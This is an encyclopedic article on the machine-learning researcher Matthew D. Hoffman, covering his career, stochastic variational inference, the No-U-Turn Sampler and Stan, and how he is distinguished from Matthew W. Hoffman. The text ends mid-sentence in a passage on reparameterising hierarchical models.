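# Matthew D. Hoffman: his research from Bayesian inference to language models

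## Career, basic ideas and the other Matthew Hoffman

Matthew D. Hoffman is a machine-learning researcher, most recently at Google DeepMind, who works on probabilistic models and the algorithms that fit them to data. A probabilistic model describes how data might have come about, and usually includes unobserved quantities, such as the subjects of a document or the instruments playing in a recording. Inference means working out those quantities from the data. For most interesting models, nobody can do this exactly, so researchers approximate.

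Hoffman is best known for two methods for approximate Bayesian inference. Stochastic variational inference works on very large datasets, and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which he devised with the statistician Andrew Gelman, is the main inference algorithm in the statistical software package Stan. Both methods are general, so a scientist with a new model can often use them without inventing a new inference algorithm. In 2023 he and colleagues at Google applied related ideas to language models in TRICE, a training method that treats a model's written reasoning as the hidden quantity to be inferred.

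### Career

Hoffman came to Bayesian modelling through music. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Graphical Models for the Analysis and Synthesis of Musical Audio* (2010), he thanks people at Columbia University's Computer Music Center for getting him interested in computational music research. He later encountered Bayesian modelling in a class during his PhD, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Learning Bayesian Statistics' *#78 Exploring MCMC Sampler Algorithms, with Matt D. Hoffman* (2023). He did the PhD in computer science at Princeton, where he worked in the Sound Lab with Perry Cook and David Blei, according to his VideoLectures biography, *Matt Hoffman*. His earliest papers in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography, are listed under *Matthew Hoffman 0001* and date from 2006. He wrote them with Cook about synthesizers that aim for a sound with chosen properties.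 Blei, a specialist in topic models, joined as a co-author in 2008. A department notice, Lawson's *M Hoffman FPO* (2010), scheduled the thesis defence for 12 October 2010.

The thesis applies one family of models to several musical problems. To measure how similar two songs sound, Hoffman represented short slices of each song as vectors and had the model infer a set of recurring sound types across the collection. He then described each song by its proportions of these types. Comparing those proportions retrieved similar songs better than earlier methods did, and with less computation. It also avoided "hubs", songs that earlier systems wrongly rated as similar to everything. A second model predicted which tags ("rap", "happy", "driving music") fit a song. Two more separated recordings into their component sounds without being told how many there were. In a test on three songs, one of them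 inferred a number of components close to the number that worked best for a version that needed it in advance. Another chapter rebuilds Young MC's "Bust a Move" out of spoken words.

Hoffman described three steps behind this work: write down a model of the data, derive an algorithm that infers the model's hidden quantities, and use the results. He called the second step the central computational challenge, and most of his work since has been on it.

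After Princeton, he became a postdoctoral researcher with Gelman in Columbia's statistics department. The Columbia University page *Matt Hoffman* lists him on the Petascale Hierarchical Modeling project and includes efficient approximate inference, audio and text among his interests. In November 2011, he was developing NUTS in Matlab while the group prepared Stan for release, according to *stan uses nuts* (2011), a post on Gelman's blog.

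Hoffman next worked at Adobe. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (Hoffman, Blei and colleagues, 2013) lists his address as Adobe Research in San Francisco. His publications from these years, and from the year or two after while the backlog came out, cover a wide range of topics. Some continue the audio work, such as removing echo from recorded speech. Others seem like natural topics for an Adobe researcher: recommendations for Behance (Adobe's site for showing creative work), patterns in how visitors click through websites, and personalized photo edits. A 2015 paper fits a model of stars and galaxies to astronomical images.

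The order of Hoffman's moves is more certain than the exact years. A third-party profile, DeepAI's *Matthew D. Hoffman*, lists him at Princeton from 2004 to 2010, at Adobe from 2012 to 2016 and at Google since 2016. The dated documents are consistent with those years, but none of them gives the month of a move.

At Google he has worked on samplers, on software for probabilistic modelling and on applications. Google Research's page *Matthew D. Hoffman* lists a 2020 model of how the COVID-19 infection rate changed with people's movements. He also returned to music as a co-author of Music Transformer (2019), a neural network that generates pieces about a minute long. It represents the relative timing of notes with memory that grows in proportion to the length of a piece, whereas earlier methods needed memory that grew with the square of the length. In 2024 he was an invited speaker at AISTATS,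 a statistics and machine-learning conference. The conference's *Invited Talk* (2024) describes him as a research scientist at Google and a co-creator of Stan.

The latest firm evidence of his position dates from November 2024, when the chapter *Running Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Modern Hardware and Software* (Sountsov, Carroll and Hoffman, 2024) listed all three at Google DeepMind. Carroll's own list of publications shows that a paper by Carroll, Hoffman and others on forecasting quantities that vary across space and time had appeared in *Nature Communications* two months earlier. It is unclear whether Hoffman still holds the post in late 2026. His dblp page, last updated in May 2025, lists nothing after 2024, and a July 2026 copy of his page on another index, ML Anthology's *Hoffman, Matthew D*, lists nothing after 2023. Neither gap is strong evidence that he has left, because the dblp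 page also omits the November 2024 chapter and ML Anthology files papers under several forms of his name.

### Hidden quantities and two ways to infer them

The model Hoffman used to compare songs also works on text, with documents in place of songs, words in place of sounds, and topics in place of recurring sound types. A two-word document is enough to show the ideas that the rest of his work relies on.

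Suppose the words are "star" and "record", and there are two possible topics, music and astronomy. The topic behind each word is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model that has to be inferred. "Star" makes up 1% of the words in either topic, while "record" makes up 2% in music and 1% in astronomy. The document mixes the two topics in unknown proportions, and every mix is equally likely before the words are seen. The unknown mix makes the words' topics correlated, because in a document that is mostly about music, both words probably come from music. Averaged over all possible mixes, the chance is 1/3 that both words come from music, 1/3 that both come from astronomy, and 1/6 for each of the two ways that one word can come from each topic.

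Multiplying each combination's chance by the word frequencies gives the probability that the combination arises and produces the two words. For the combination with music twice, this is 1/3 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 67 in a million.

| Topic of "star" | Topic of "record" | Probability, per million | Posterior | Best approximation with independent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| music | music | 67 | 4/9 (44%) | 39% |
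| astronomy | astronomy | 33 | 2/9 (22%) | 14% |
| music | astronomy | 17 | 1/9 (11%) | 18% |
| astronomy | music | 33 | 2/9 (22%) | 30% |

The third column adds up to 150 in a million. That total is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the data after summing over every value of the latent variables. Dividing each entry by the total gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the data. The word "star" is neutral on its own, but its posterior probability of belonging to the music topic is 5/9, because "record" is more typical of music and the two words probably share a topic.

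Four combinations are easy to add up, but a 200-word document and a model with 100 topics have 10 to the power of 400, too many for any computer to add up. Hoffman notes in his thesis that the individual entries are still easy to compute. Only the total cannot be computed, and both main families of approximation avoid the need for it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the sum with a long sequence of random samples, each of which depends on the one before. The simplest version, Gibbs sampling, starts from any guess and redraws one label at a time while holding the other fixed. If "record" currently has the label music, then "star" gets music with probability 2/3, since the table gives 67 against 33. If "record" has astronomy, the probability is 1/3. The sampler then redraws "record" in the same way. Each redraw compares only two entries of the table, so there is no need to compute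 the total. Over a long run, the chain visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability, and the two words share a topic two-thirds of the time.

Sountsov and colleagues separate two sources of error in such estimates. The first is bias from the starting guess, which affects the early samples but, for well-behaved chains, shrinks exponentially as one discards more of them. The second is random error. Its variance equals the variance of the quantity itself divided by the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. For the chance that the two words share a topic, an effective sample size of 100 leaves a typical error of about 4.7 percentage points, and 10,000 reduces it to about 0.5. More sampling can therefore keep improving the estimate, but a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples.

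Variational inference turns the problem into optimization. It picks a family of simpler distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual choice of family treats the unknowns as independent of one another. For data x, latent variables z and a candidate distribution q, the search maximizes the right-hand side of

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x, z)] − E_q[log q(z)],

where E_q means an average over values of z drawn from q. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which stays unknown but does not depend on q. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two agree. Raising the bound therefore pulls q towards the posterior.

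For the two-word document, the search finishes after a few rounds of updates, and the table's last column shows the result. The probabilities for the individual words are nearly right. "Star" is assigned to music with probability 56%, which matches the true figure to the nearest point, and "record" with probability 69% instead of 67%. But the approximation loses the link between the words, giving a 52% probability that they share a topic when the correct figure is 67%. Running the search longer would not help, because it has already found the best distribution in its family. A richer family would be more accurate but take more computation.

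MCMC is usually slower than variational inference, but its error shrinks the longer it runs, whereas variational inference keeps a bias. Hoffman compared the two in a 2017 paper on neural networks that generate images. Researchers nearly always trained these networks with variational methods, but he used MCMC instead. According to Google Research's abstract, this produced sharper images and higher probabilities for data held back from training. The extra computation was "significant, but not prohibitive".

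In his thesis, Hoffman warned that a Gibbs sampler run for a finite time usually explores the area around one good explanation and never reaches another far away, so the guarantee of eventual accuracy can be worth little in practice. He added that one good explanation is often enough. Sampling can also run much faster on a graphics chip. Sountsov and colleagues ran 64 chains of 1,000 steps each on a credit-scoring problem with 1,000 records. This took 27 seconds on a 28-core processor and 2.4 seconds on a graphics chip, for practically the same effective sample size. These times exclude the hand-tuning they did beforehand, so the figures show what the hardware can do more than what an ordinary user would get.

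### The other Matthew Hoffman

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind released BOND, a method for aligning language models with human preferences. One of its authors, "Matt Hoffman", is almost certainly not Matthew D. Hoffman, though the two could be confused because Matthew D. Hoffman had worked on language models the year before.

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a second model, trained on human preferences, picks the best one. This works well but takes about N times as much computation per reply. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model to imitate the distribution of those best answers, so that it needs to write only one when used.

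The bibliography dblp has separate pages for Matthew D. Hoffman and Matthew W. Hoffman, whom it labels *Matt Hoffman 0001*. Matthew W. is at Google DeepMind in London and was earlier at the University of British Columbia and at Cambridge. He works mainly on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. *BOND* is on his dblp page but not on Matthew D.'s. Another index, researchr, also attributes *BOND* to him, under the name "Matthew Hoffman 0002", which dblp lists as one of his aliases.

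That second index uses dblp's numbering, so it adds little independent evidence, and dblp does make mistakes. It credits Matthew W. with a paper on synthesizing audio textures, but the abstract appears on Google Research's page for Matthew D., whose work it fits much better. The co-authors are stronger evidence. Bobak Shahriari, one of the BOND team, has published with Matthew W. since 2013. A 2023 paper on reinforcement learning lists Shahriari, Abram Friesen (also of BOND) and "Matthew W. Hoffman", with the middle initial. Piotr Stanczyk, a third BOND author, wrote a paper on distributed computing with Matthew W. in 2021. None of the three appears among Matthew D.'s co-authors in dblp. The BOND paper is therefore almost certainly by Matthew W., and the only reason for doubt is that it prints his name without a middle initial.

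The two men are easy to confuse because both have published from Google DeepMind and both sign some papers without an initial. ML Anthology's *Hoffman, Matthew* page lists BOND alongside Matthew D.'s papers on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes NUTS.

The profile of Matthew D. on the website Bayesian Statistics contains a different error. It credits him with co-inventing Adam, an optimization algorithm that became a standard choice for training neural networks, but Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba invented it. The profile also gives 2011 as the year of Hoffman's PhD, but his thesis is dated 2010.

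## Stochastic variational inference

Classical variational inference must process an entire dataset each time it updates the quantities that all the data share. This is manageable for a few thousand documents, but with millions of articles a single round can take days. Stochastic variational inference (SVI), which Hoffman developed with Blei and others between 2010 and 2013, updates the shared quantities after processing a small random sample.

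### Topic models and the cost of a full pass

The two-word document in the previous section was a small example of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model in which each document mixes several topics. Each of LDA's K topics is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The word frequencies of the two topics were given in that example, but they are unknown in a real collection, and people usually fit the model to find them.

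The topics are global variables because every document depends on them. A document's mix of topics and the topic label of each of its words are local variables. Once the topics are known, one document's local variables carry no information about another's.

Researchers call the independence approximation from the two-word example the mean-field assumption. For LDA it reads:

q(β, θ, z) = ∏ q(β_k | λ_k) × ∏ q(θ_d | γ_d) × ∏ q(z_dn | φ_dn)

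Here β_k is topic k, θ_d is the mix of document d, and z_dn is the label of its nth word. The algorithm adjusts the numbers λ, γ and φ to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the bound on the log marginal likelihood introduced earlier. One of the ELBO's two terms is higher when q puts more probability on explanations that fit the words, and the other, the entropy of q, is higher when q is more spread out.

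In LDA, the entry of λ for topic k and word v is roughly the number of times v occurs in the collection with label k, plus a small constant η from the prior. The classical algorithm first fits the local variables of every document, then recomputes these counts by adding up the label probabilities of every word in the collection. Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that this is especially wasteful at the start. The initial topics are random, so the whole first pass compares documents with topics that reflect nothing in the data.

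### The algorithm

Apart from a term for the topics themselves, the ELBO is a sum with one term per document. A random sample of documents, scaled up, therefore gives an estimate of the sum that is right on average. SVI repeats four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of S documents at random from the D documents in the collection.
2. Hold the topics fixed and fit the mix and word labels of each sampled document.
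3. Compute λ̂, the value λ would take if the whole collection looked like the minibatch. For LDA this means multiplying the minibatch's counts by D/S and adding η.
4. Average the result with the old value: λ(t) = (1 − ρ(t)) λ(t−1) + ρ(t) λ̂.

Suppose a collection has a million documents, and the current λ for "orchestra" in a music topic is 10,000. A minibatch of 500 documents contains ten occurrences of the word, all assigned to the music topic. Scaling by 2,000 gives λ̂ = 20,000, ignoring η. With ρ = 0.01, the new value is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 10,100. The ten occurrences might all come from one concert review, so λ̂ could be far off, but the small step limits its effect on λ. If the next minibatch does not contain "orchestra", the same step size lowers λ to 9,999.

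The change in each update is ρ(λ̂ − λ), and λ̂ − λ is a noisy estimate of the natural gradient of the ELBO. An ordinary gradient gives the direction of steepest ascent when distance is the difference between parameter values, which is a poor measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, two normal distributions with means 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 10,000 are almost identical. Two others, with means 0 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, barely overlap, although their parameters are much closer. The natural gradient uses a distance based on how much the distributions differ.

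Computing the natural gradient normally means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a large matrix, the Fisher information. In this class of models, the ordinary gradient already contains that matrix as a factor, so the matrix and its inverse cancel, leaving the classical full-data update minus the current λ. A natural-gradient step with ρ = 1 on the full data is therefore the classical update. SVI replaces the full-data quantity with the minibatch estimate λ̂. Sato had published a similar algorithm in 2001 for a narrower set of models.

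For the noise to average out, the step sizes must shrink, but not too fast. The two conditions are

∑ ρ(t) = ∞ and ∑ ρ(t)² < ∞.

The first condition lets the parameters travel any distance from a bad starting point, and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Hoffman and colleagues used ρ(t) = (t + τ)^(−κ), which meets both conditions when κ is above 0.5 and at most 1. The algorithm then converges to a local optimum of the ELBO, which may not be the best one.

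### Experiments on large collections

The LDA version came first. Hoffman, Bach and Blei tested it in *Online Learning for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2010), using 100 topics on 352,549 articles from the journal *Nature* and 100,000 from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity (lower is better) on held-out documents. A perplexity of 580 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a uniform choice among 580 words. They reported an upper bound because the exact perplexity is intractable to compute.

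Larger minibatches improved perplexity, but the gain was small beyond 256 documents. After five hours of computation on Wikipedia, the best perplexity was 675 with one document per update, 588 with 256 and 580 with 4,096. The best setting on both collections used κ = 0.5, the only value tested for which convergence isn't guaranteed.

In a second test, they gave the online and classical algorithms 24 hours each. On *Nature*, the online algorithm found an equally good solution with much less computation, and on Wikipedia it found a better one. Running the classical algorithm on only 10,000 documents made it fast but made its predictions worse.

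They also wrote a script that downloaded random Wikipedia articles and analyzed them as they arrived. It processed about 3.3 million articles in under three days, and the topics had converged after about half of them. One topic's top words included "road", "west" and "language" after 2,048 articles, and "business", "industry" and "companies" after 65,536. The online algorithm also beat the classical one when both used the same 98,000 articles, so its advantage did not come only from seeing more data. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that noisy steps may help it avoid poor local optima.

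*Online Learning for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* won the NeurIPS conference's Test of Time Award in 2021. The award page credits the paper with making LDA practical on several hundred thousand documents for the first time.

The 2013 paper extended the algorithm to a large class of models with local and global variables, including mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorization. Hoffman and colleagues tested it on three document collections, holding out 10,000 documents from each. They used part of each held-out document to estimate its topic mix, then measured the log probability of the remaining words, where scores closer to zero are better.

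| Model | *Nature* (350,000 documents) | *New York Times* (1.8 million) | Wikipedia (3.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, 50 topics | −7.23 | −7.68 | −7.43 |
| LDA, 100 topics | −7.26 | −7.66 | −7.41 |
| LDA, 300 topics | −7.86 | −7.98 | −7.74 |
| Hierarchical Dirichlet process | −6.97 | −7.38 | −7.07 |

The hierarchical Dirichlet process is a topic model that infers the number of topics from the data. It gave a typical held-out word a probability about 30% to 40% higher than the best LDA model did on each collection. LDA with 300 topics overfitted. Comparing models at this scale would have been impractical with the classical algorithm, which could handle only about 100,000 documents. On subsets of that size, the classical algorithm converged more slowly than SVI did on the full collections, and to a worse result. SVI also had more data in that comparison, so the 2010 test on identical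 articles is better evidence for the algorithm itself.

The two papers report different best settings. In 2013 the best results came with κ close to 1, although the minibatch size and τ also differed. The convergence theory evidently leaves much of the choice of settings to trial and error.

### Lost correlations and local optima

SVI still makes the mean-field assumption, so it ignores dependencies between unknowns, as in the two-word document. It also tends to get stuck in poor local optima. Hoffman worked on both problems within two years.

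Hoffman and Blei (2014), in *Structured Stochastic Variational Inference*, restored the dependence between global and local variables. Their approximation has the form

q(z, β) = ∏ q(β_k) × ∏ q(z_n | β),

where z_n now stands for all the local variables of item n. At each update, the algorithm draws a specific set of topics from q(β) and fits the local variables to that draw. Labels can therefore change with the topics, whereas in ordinary SVI they depend only on averages over the topics. The global parameters remain independent of one another.

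On 3.8 million Wikipedia articles, the structured method predicted held-out documents well regardless of the prior's settings, while ordinary SVI was very sensitive to them. The structured method used Gibbs sampling for the local variables, which took about 50% more computation than the mean-field version of that step. The difference between methods was larger on artificial data, 1,000 points that Hoffman and Blei generated from a mixture with 56 active components. Mean-field inference found 17 of the components, a simplified structured method used 54, and a Gibbs sampler used 55.

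Hoffman and Blei concluded that local optima, rather than the crudeness of mean-field distributions, may be the main weakness of mean-field methods, at least for large models with many competing explanations. They started ordinary SVI from the structured method's solution and made one more pass through Wikipedia. It reached a much higher ELBO than it did from a random start, which showed that a good mean-field solution existed and that SVI had failed to find it from the random start.

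If so, a better search might help even without a richer approximation. Theis and Hoffman (2015), in *A trust-region method for stochastic variational inference with applications to streaming data*, kept the mean-field assumption and replaced the natural-gradient step with

λ(t+1) = argmax over λ of { L_n(λ) − ξ(t) KL(λ, λ(t)) },

where L_n is the ELBO estimated from the sampled data and ξ sets the penalty for moving away from the current distribution. They solve this approximately, by alternating several times between the local and global variables. Ordinary SVI is the special case of a single round that starts from the current λ.

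The extra rounds matter because they allow each step to start from a new assignment of data to components. In ordinary SVI, a mixture component that fits the data badly receives few data points, loses prior weight and then receives even fewer. Theis and Hoffman began each step by spreading the sampled data equally over all components, so that each had a chance to fit some of it. On images of handwritten digits, ordinary SVI used fewer than half of its 40 components and reached a much lower ELBO. On Wikipedia, they tried random settings and gave the trust-region method half as many passes to make running times about equal. The trust-region method consistently did better, and with 100 topics nearly all its runs were good, while the results of ordinary SVI varied widely.

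The improvement was greatest on streaming data, where the size of the dataset keeps changing. Theis and Hoffman added incoming articles to a database and sampled from it continually. Ordinary SVI soon got stuck, while the trust-region version did at least as well as the best ordinary run on the full, fixed dataset. The trust-region version still did worse on streaming data than on the fixed dataset, and its step sizes needed hand-tuning. It also does not recover the correlations that mean-field inference discards.

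### Gradient descent as a sampler

SVI shrinks its steps to get rid of noise, whereas *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how to use the noise for inference. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, also follows gradients from minibatches. With a constant step size, it approaches an optimum and then keeps bouncing around it. The positions it visits form a distribution, and a suitable step size can make that distribution resemble the posterior.

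For a single parameter, let a be the curvature of the average loss at its minimum, b² the variance of the gradient from one data point, N the number of data points, S the minibatch size and ε the step size. The positions have variance εb²/(2Sa), and the posterior has variance 1/(Na). The two are equal when ε = 2S/(Nb²). For 10,000 data points, minibatches of 100 and b² = 1, the step size should be 0.02.

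The result assumes Gaussian gradient noise of constant size, small steps and a loss that is close to quadratic near the optimum. With many parameters, one step size cannot match the posterior in every direction, but a full matrix of step sizes can. In a regression on wine ratings with 11 input variables, the mismatch with the posterior (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 18.7 with a single step size, 0.7 with the matrix and 44.7 with a standard variational method. On protein data with 8 input variables, the single step size did worse than the variational method (1,001 against 478), while the matrix reached 1.8. The matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, so this version is impractical for large models.

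Mandt and colleagues also showed that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, no sampler that relies only on minibatch gradients can produce more than one effectively independent posterior sample per pass through the data.

### Current use

Researchers still use SVI for large datasets. MuTopia, a model of where mutations occur in cancer genomes, uses it to handle millions of mutations, according to *Topographical archetypes of somatic mutagenesis in cancer*. Each update samples stretches of the genome and combines information from all the tumour samples. *Joint modeling of cellular heterogeneity and condition effects with scPCA* applies SVI to gene activity in large collections of single cells.

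The name "stochastic variational inference" now covers more than the 2013 algorithm, which needs models with closed-form updates. Later "black-box" methods estimate gradients by sampling from q, so they work for many more models. The probabilistic programming package NumPyro has a built-in routine called SVI. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* runs this routine with the Adam optimizer for 30,000 steps of decreasing size and does not use a closed-form average of old and new values.

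The original update is still in use. *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* (2025) uses minibatches and natural gradients much as the 2013 paper did. *Amortized Structured Stochastic Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models* (2026) builds on the structured version to handle data that may not fit in memory.

In *Convergence of projected stochastic natural gradient variational inference*, Guilmeau, Hendrikx and Forbes (2026) write that the convergence of stochastic natural-gradient methods is not fully understood. They studied a variant that keeps the parameters within a set region, and proved that it quickly gets close to the optimum with fixed step and batch sizes. To reach the optimum itself, the steps must shrink or the batches must grow.

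## The No-U-Turn Sampler and probabilistic programming

Hoffman and Gelman posted the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) online in 2011. It removed the need for expert tuning in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a fast form of MCMC. NUTS is used in Stan, a probabilistic programming language in which scientists write a statistical model as a program and the software does the inference.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

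Gibbs sampling changes one unknown at a time. When parameters are strongly correlated, each change has to be small, and the chain wanders slowly. HMC moves all the parameters together. It treats their current values, θ, as the position of a particle rolling over a landscape in which more probable values lie lower. One iteration has three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum r, with each component drawn from a standard normal distribution.
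2. Simulate its motion for several "leapfrog" steps of size ε. Each step consists of r ← r + (ε/2)∇log p(θ), then θ ← θ + εr, then r ← r + (ε/2)∇log p(θ).
3. Accept the end point (θ′, r′) with probability min{1, exp[log p(θ′) − ½r′·r′ − log p(θ) + ½r·r]}. Otherwise, stay at θ.

Here p(θ) is the posterior up to a constant, which cancels in step 3 and has no effect on the gradient.

Suppose the posterior is a standard normal distribution, whose log density has gradient −θ. From position θ = 1 and momentum r = 1, a leapfrog step of size 0.5 first lowers the momentum to 0.75, then moves the particle to 1.375, then lowers the momentum to 0.41. The acceptance probability is 97%. An exact simulation would keep the particle's energy constant, and the acceptance probability would be 100%. Leapfrog errors usually don't build up along the path, so HMC can propose distant points that still have a good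 chance of acceptance.

The number of steps is harder to choose. From the same start, six steps take the particle to −0.88, and six more bring it back to 0.75, so the second half of the computation mostly undoes the first. With too few steps, successive samples are close together and the chain moves in a random walk. Hoffman and Gelman (2014) tested four models in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* and found that the best path length, the step size times the number of steps, varied by a factor of about 100. Users had to find it through preliminary runs, which took some expertise to interpret.

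The effort could be worthwhile because the computation HMC needs per independent sample grows roughly as D^(5/4), where D is the number of parameters. For random-walk Metropolis, which proposes moves without using gradients, it grows as D². Having sixteen times as many parameters therefore multiplies the computation by about 32 for HMC and 256 for random-walk Metropolis.

### Doubling the path

The particle starts to come back toward its starting point when (θ′ − θ)·r′ becomes negative. A sampler that simply stopped the path then and moved to that point could converge to the wrong distribution. A path run in reverse from there might not stop at the original start, so moves in the two directions would not balance.

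NUTS avoids this by growing the path at both ends. It draws a random momentum as before, then a threshold u, chosen uniformly between zero and exp[log p(θ) − ½r·r]. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose at random whether to extend the path forwards or backwards in simulated time.
2. Double the path in that direction, adding one leapfrog step the first time, then two, then four, and so on.
3. Call the position and momentum θ⁻ and r⁻ at the backward end, and θ⁺ and r⁺ at the forward end. Stop if (θ⁺ − θ⁻)·r⁻ or (θ⁺ − θ⁻)·r⁺ is negative.

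Suppose there is one parameter, the ends of the path are at −1 and 2, and the momentum at the right-hand end is −0.5. Multiplying the displacement between the ends by the momentum gives (2 − (−1)) × (−0.5) = −1.5. The path stops because the product is negative, which means that going further would move the right-hand end back towards the left. If the momentum were 0.5, the product would be 1.5, and doubling would continue unless the other end failed its test.

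NUTS also applies the test to the halves, quarters and smaller sections that the doubling creates, and it stops if the simulation becomes extremely inaccurate. If a section within the newest half fails the test, NUTS discards that whole half, because a path started there would have stopped before reaching its full length. The candidates for the next sample are the remaining points on the path where exp[log p(θ) − ½r·r] is at least u. Each candidate could have produced the same path with the same probability, so choosing among them preserves the posterior.

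Hoffman and Gelman found a better rule than choosing uniformly among the candidates, though a uniform choice would also be valid. After each successful doubling, NUTS moves to a random candidate in the new half with probability min(1, n′/n), where n′ is the number of candidates in the new half and n is the number in the old half. If each half has four candidates, NUTS always moves to one in the new half.

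In the post *We were measuring the speed of Stan incorrectly*, the Stan developer Bob Carpenter writes that NUTS becomes much less effective without this preference for distant points, and that Gelman had asked Hoffman for a sampler that maximized the expected squared distance between successive samples. Successive samples can tend to fall on opposite sides of the posterior, which makes them more useful than the same number of independent samples. Stan used to cap its estimate of the effective sample size at the number of iterations, so it understated NUTS's speed in such cases.

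### Tuning the step size

Users of HMC also have to choose ε. Large steps make the simulation inaccurate, and small ones waste gradients. Hoffman and Gelman set ε during a warm-up phase by adapting dual averaging, an optimization method due to Yurii Nesterov. After t iterations, the next value is

log ε = μ − (√t / γ) × [1 / (t + t₀)] × ∑ (δ − α_i),

where δ is the target acceptance rate and α_i is the average acceptance probability over the points added in the last doubling of iteration i. If acceptance has been running above the target, the sum is negative and ε grows. The constant μ is the value that log ε shrinks towards, γ controls how strongly, and t₀ steadies the first few iterations. The sampler then averages the values of log ε, giving more weight to recent ones, and fixes the result when warm-up ends. Older schemes gave too much weight to the earliest iterations, when the chain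 may still be far from the bulk of the posterior.

### Tests against tuned HMC

Hoffman and Gelman compared NUTS with HMC on four distributions. They tried ten path lengths and eight acceptance targets for HMC, and ran each combination ten times. They measured performance by effective sample size per gradient evaluation, using the parameter for which it was lowest.

| Test distribution | Dimensions | Data | NUTS compared with the best HMC setting |
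|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal | 250 | none (artificial) | about 2 times as efficient |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 1,000 credit customers | about equal |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 302 | the same customers, with interactions between variables | about equal |
| Stochastic volatility | 3,001 | 3,000 days of the S&P 500 index | about 1.5 times as efficient |

The comparison leaves out the computation needed to find HMC's best setting, so NUTS's practical advantage was larger. NUTS's performance also changed little with acceptance targets between 0.45 and 0.65. However, Hoffman and Gelman chose the constants for dual averaging by trying a few values on the stochastic volatility model, one of the four tests, and they compared NUTS only with basic HMC.

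They also ran simpler samplers on the 250-dimensional normal distribution. NUTS used about a million gradient evaluations for 1,000 warm-up iterations and 1,000 samples, and the samples covered the distribution well. Random-walk Metropolis had covered very little of it after a million iterations. Gibbs sampling did better in a million sweeps but still missed parts of it.

### Stan

General-purpose software needed a sampler that didn't require tuning. Carpenter's *Stan Language Design History* traces Stan back to C++ code without a language. While Hoffman worked on what became NUTS, Carpenter wrote a simple version of HMC from a textbook description and was astonished by how well it worked. But he had derived the gradients by hand, which would be impractical for most users. When he asked for help on Gelman's blog, John Salvatier suggested automatic differentiation, in which software computes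 exact gradients by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program.

Stan's language was based on BUGS, an older package for Bayesian models. Carpenter realized that each line of a BUGS model could add one term to a log density. For example, giving μ a standard normal prior adds −μ²/2, and stating that an observation y is normal with mean μ and variance 1 adds −(y − μ)²/2. Automatic differentiation then gives the gradient, −μ + (y − μ), and HMC needs only the log density and its gradient. Carpenter designed the language and wrote its compiler and most of the early code. Hoffman contributed NUTS, the step-size tuning and the first version of the automatic differentiation.

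The team released version 1 of Stan in August 2012. During development, the older package JAGS was still about ten times as fast as Stan on the first of the standard BUGS examples. HMC needs continuous parameters, so users themselves have to sum out discrete ones, such as the topic labels in LDA.

Michael Betancourt later improved Stan's sampler in two ways. It now weights the points on a path by their probability instead of using the cut-off at u. It also adapts a mass matrix, which rescales the parameters so that the posterior has a similar width in every direction. Hoffman and Gelman suggested such a matrix in 2014 but did not test it in their comparison. Stan's default acceptance target is now 0.8, rather than the original paper's 0.6, to reduce the number of paths on which the simulation breaks down. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, report that several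 related packages have also made NUTS their standard choice.

### Successors to Stan's sampler

Nutpie, a sampler by Adrian Seyboldt, keeps the NUTS path and dual averaging but changes how the mass matrix is estimated. Stan uses the spread of the samples during warm-up, and Nutpie adds the gradients at those samples, which HMC has already computed. For a normal distribution with variance 100, the gradients have variance 1/100, so they carry the same information about scale. Carpenter (2026) writes in *Nutpie* that the sampler is usually twice as fast as Stan's, entirely because of this change. The accompanying paper, *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence* (2026), reports gains across a wide range of models.

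A single mass matrix and step size still cannot suit a posterior whose scale varies across the parameter space. The usual example is Neal's funnel, which arises in models of grouped data, such as patients in different hospitals. When the variation between groups, τ, is close to zero, the groups' parameters must lie in a very narrow region, but they can spread widely when τ is large. A step size small enough for the narrow region is inefficient in the wide one.

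Bou-Rabee, Carpenter and colleagues addressed this in *The Within-Orbit Adaptive Leapfrog No-U-Turn Sampler* (2025), or Walnuts. It keeps the U-turn test but shortens the leapfrog steps wherever along the path the simulation would otherwise be inaccurate. Bou-Rabee describes a run that started in one of the worst parts of the funnel and escaped without manual tuning. In August 2026 the developers released Walnutpie, which combines Walnuts with a version of Nutpie's mass matrix (*Walnutpie version 0.0.1 Released*, 2026). It also replaces dual averaging with Adam, which according to the release post converges faster and is much more stable, even compared with dual averaging that includes Hoffman's stabilizing correction. Walnutpie is an early release and not an official Stan project.

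Hoffman had approached the funnel from the other side, by changing the model's coordinates. With Maria Gorinova and Dave Moore, he replaced each group parameter θ, whose average across groups is μ, with

θ(w) = wμ + τ^(w−1) (θ − μ).

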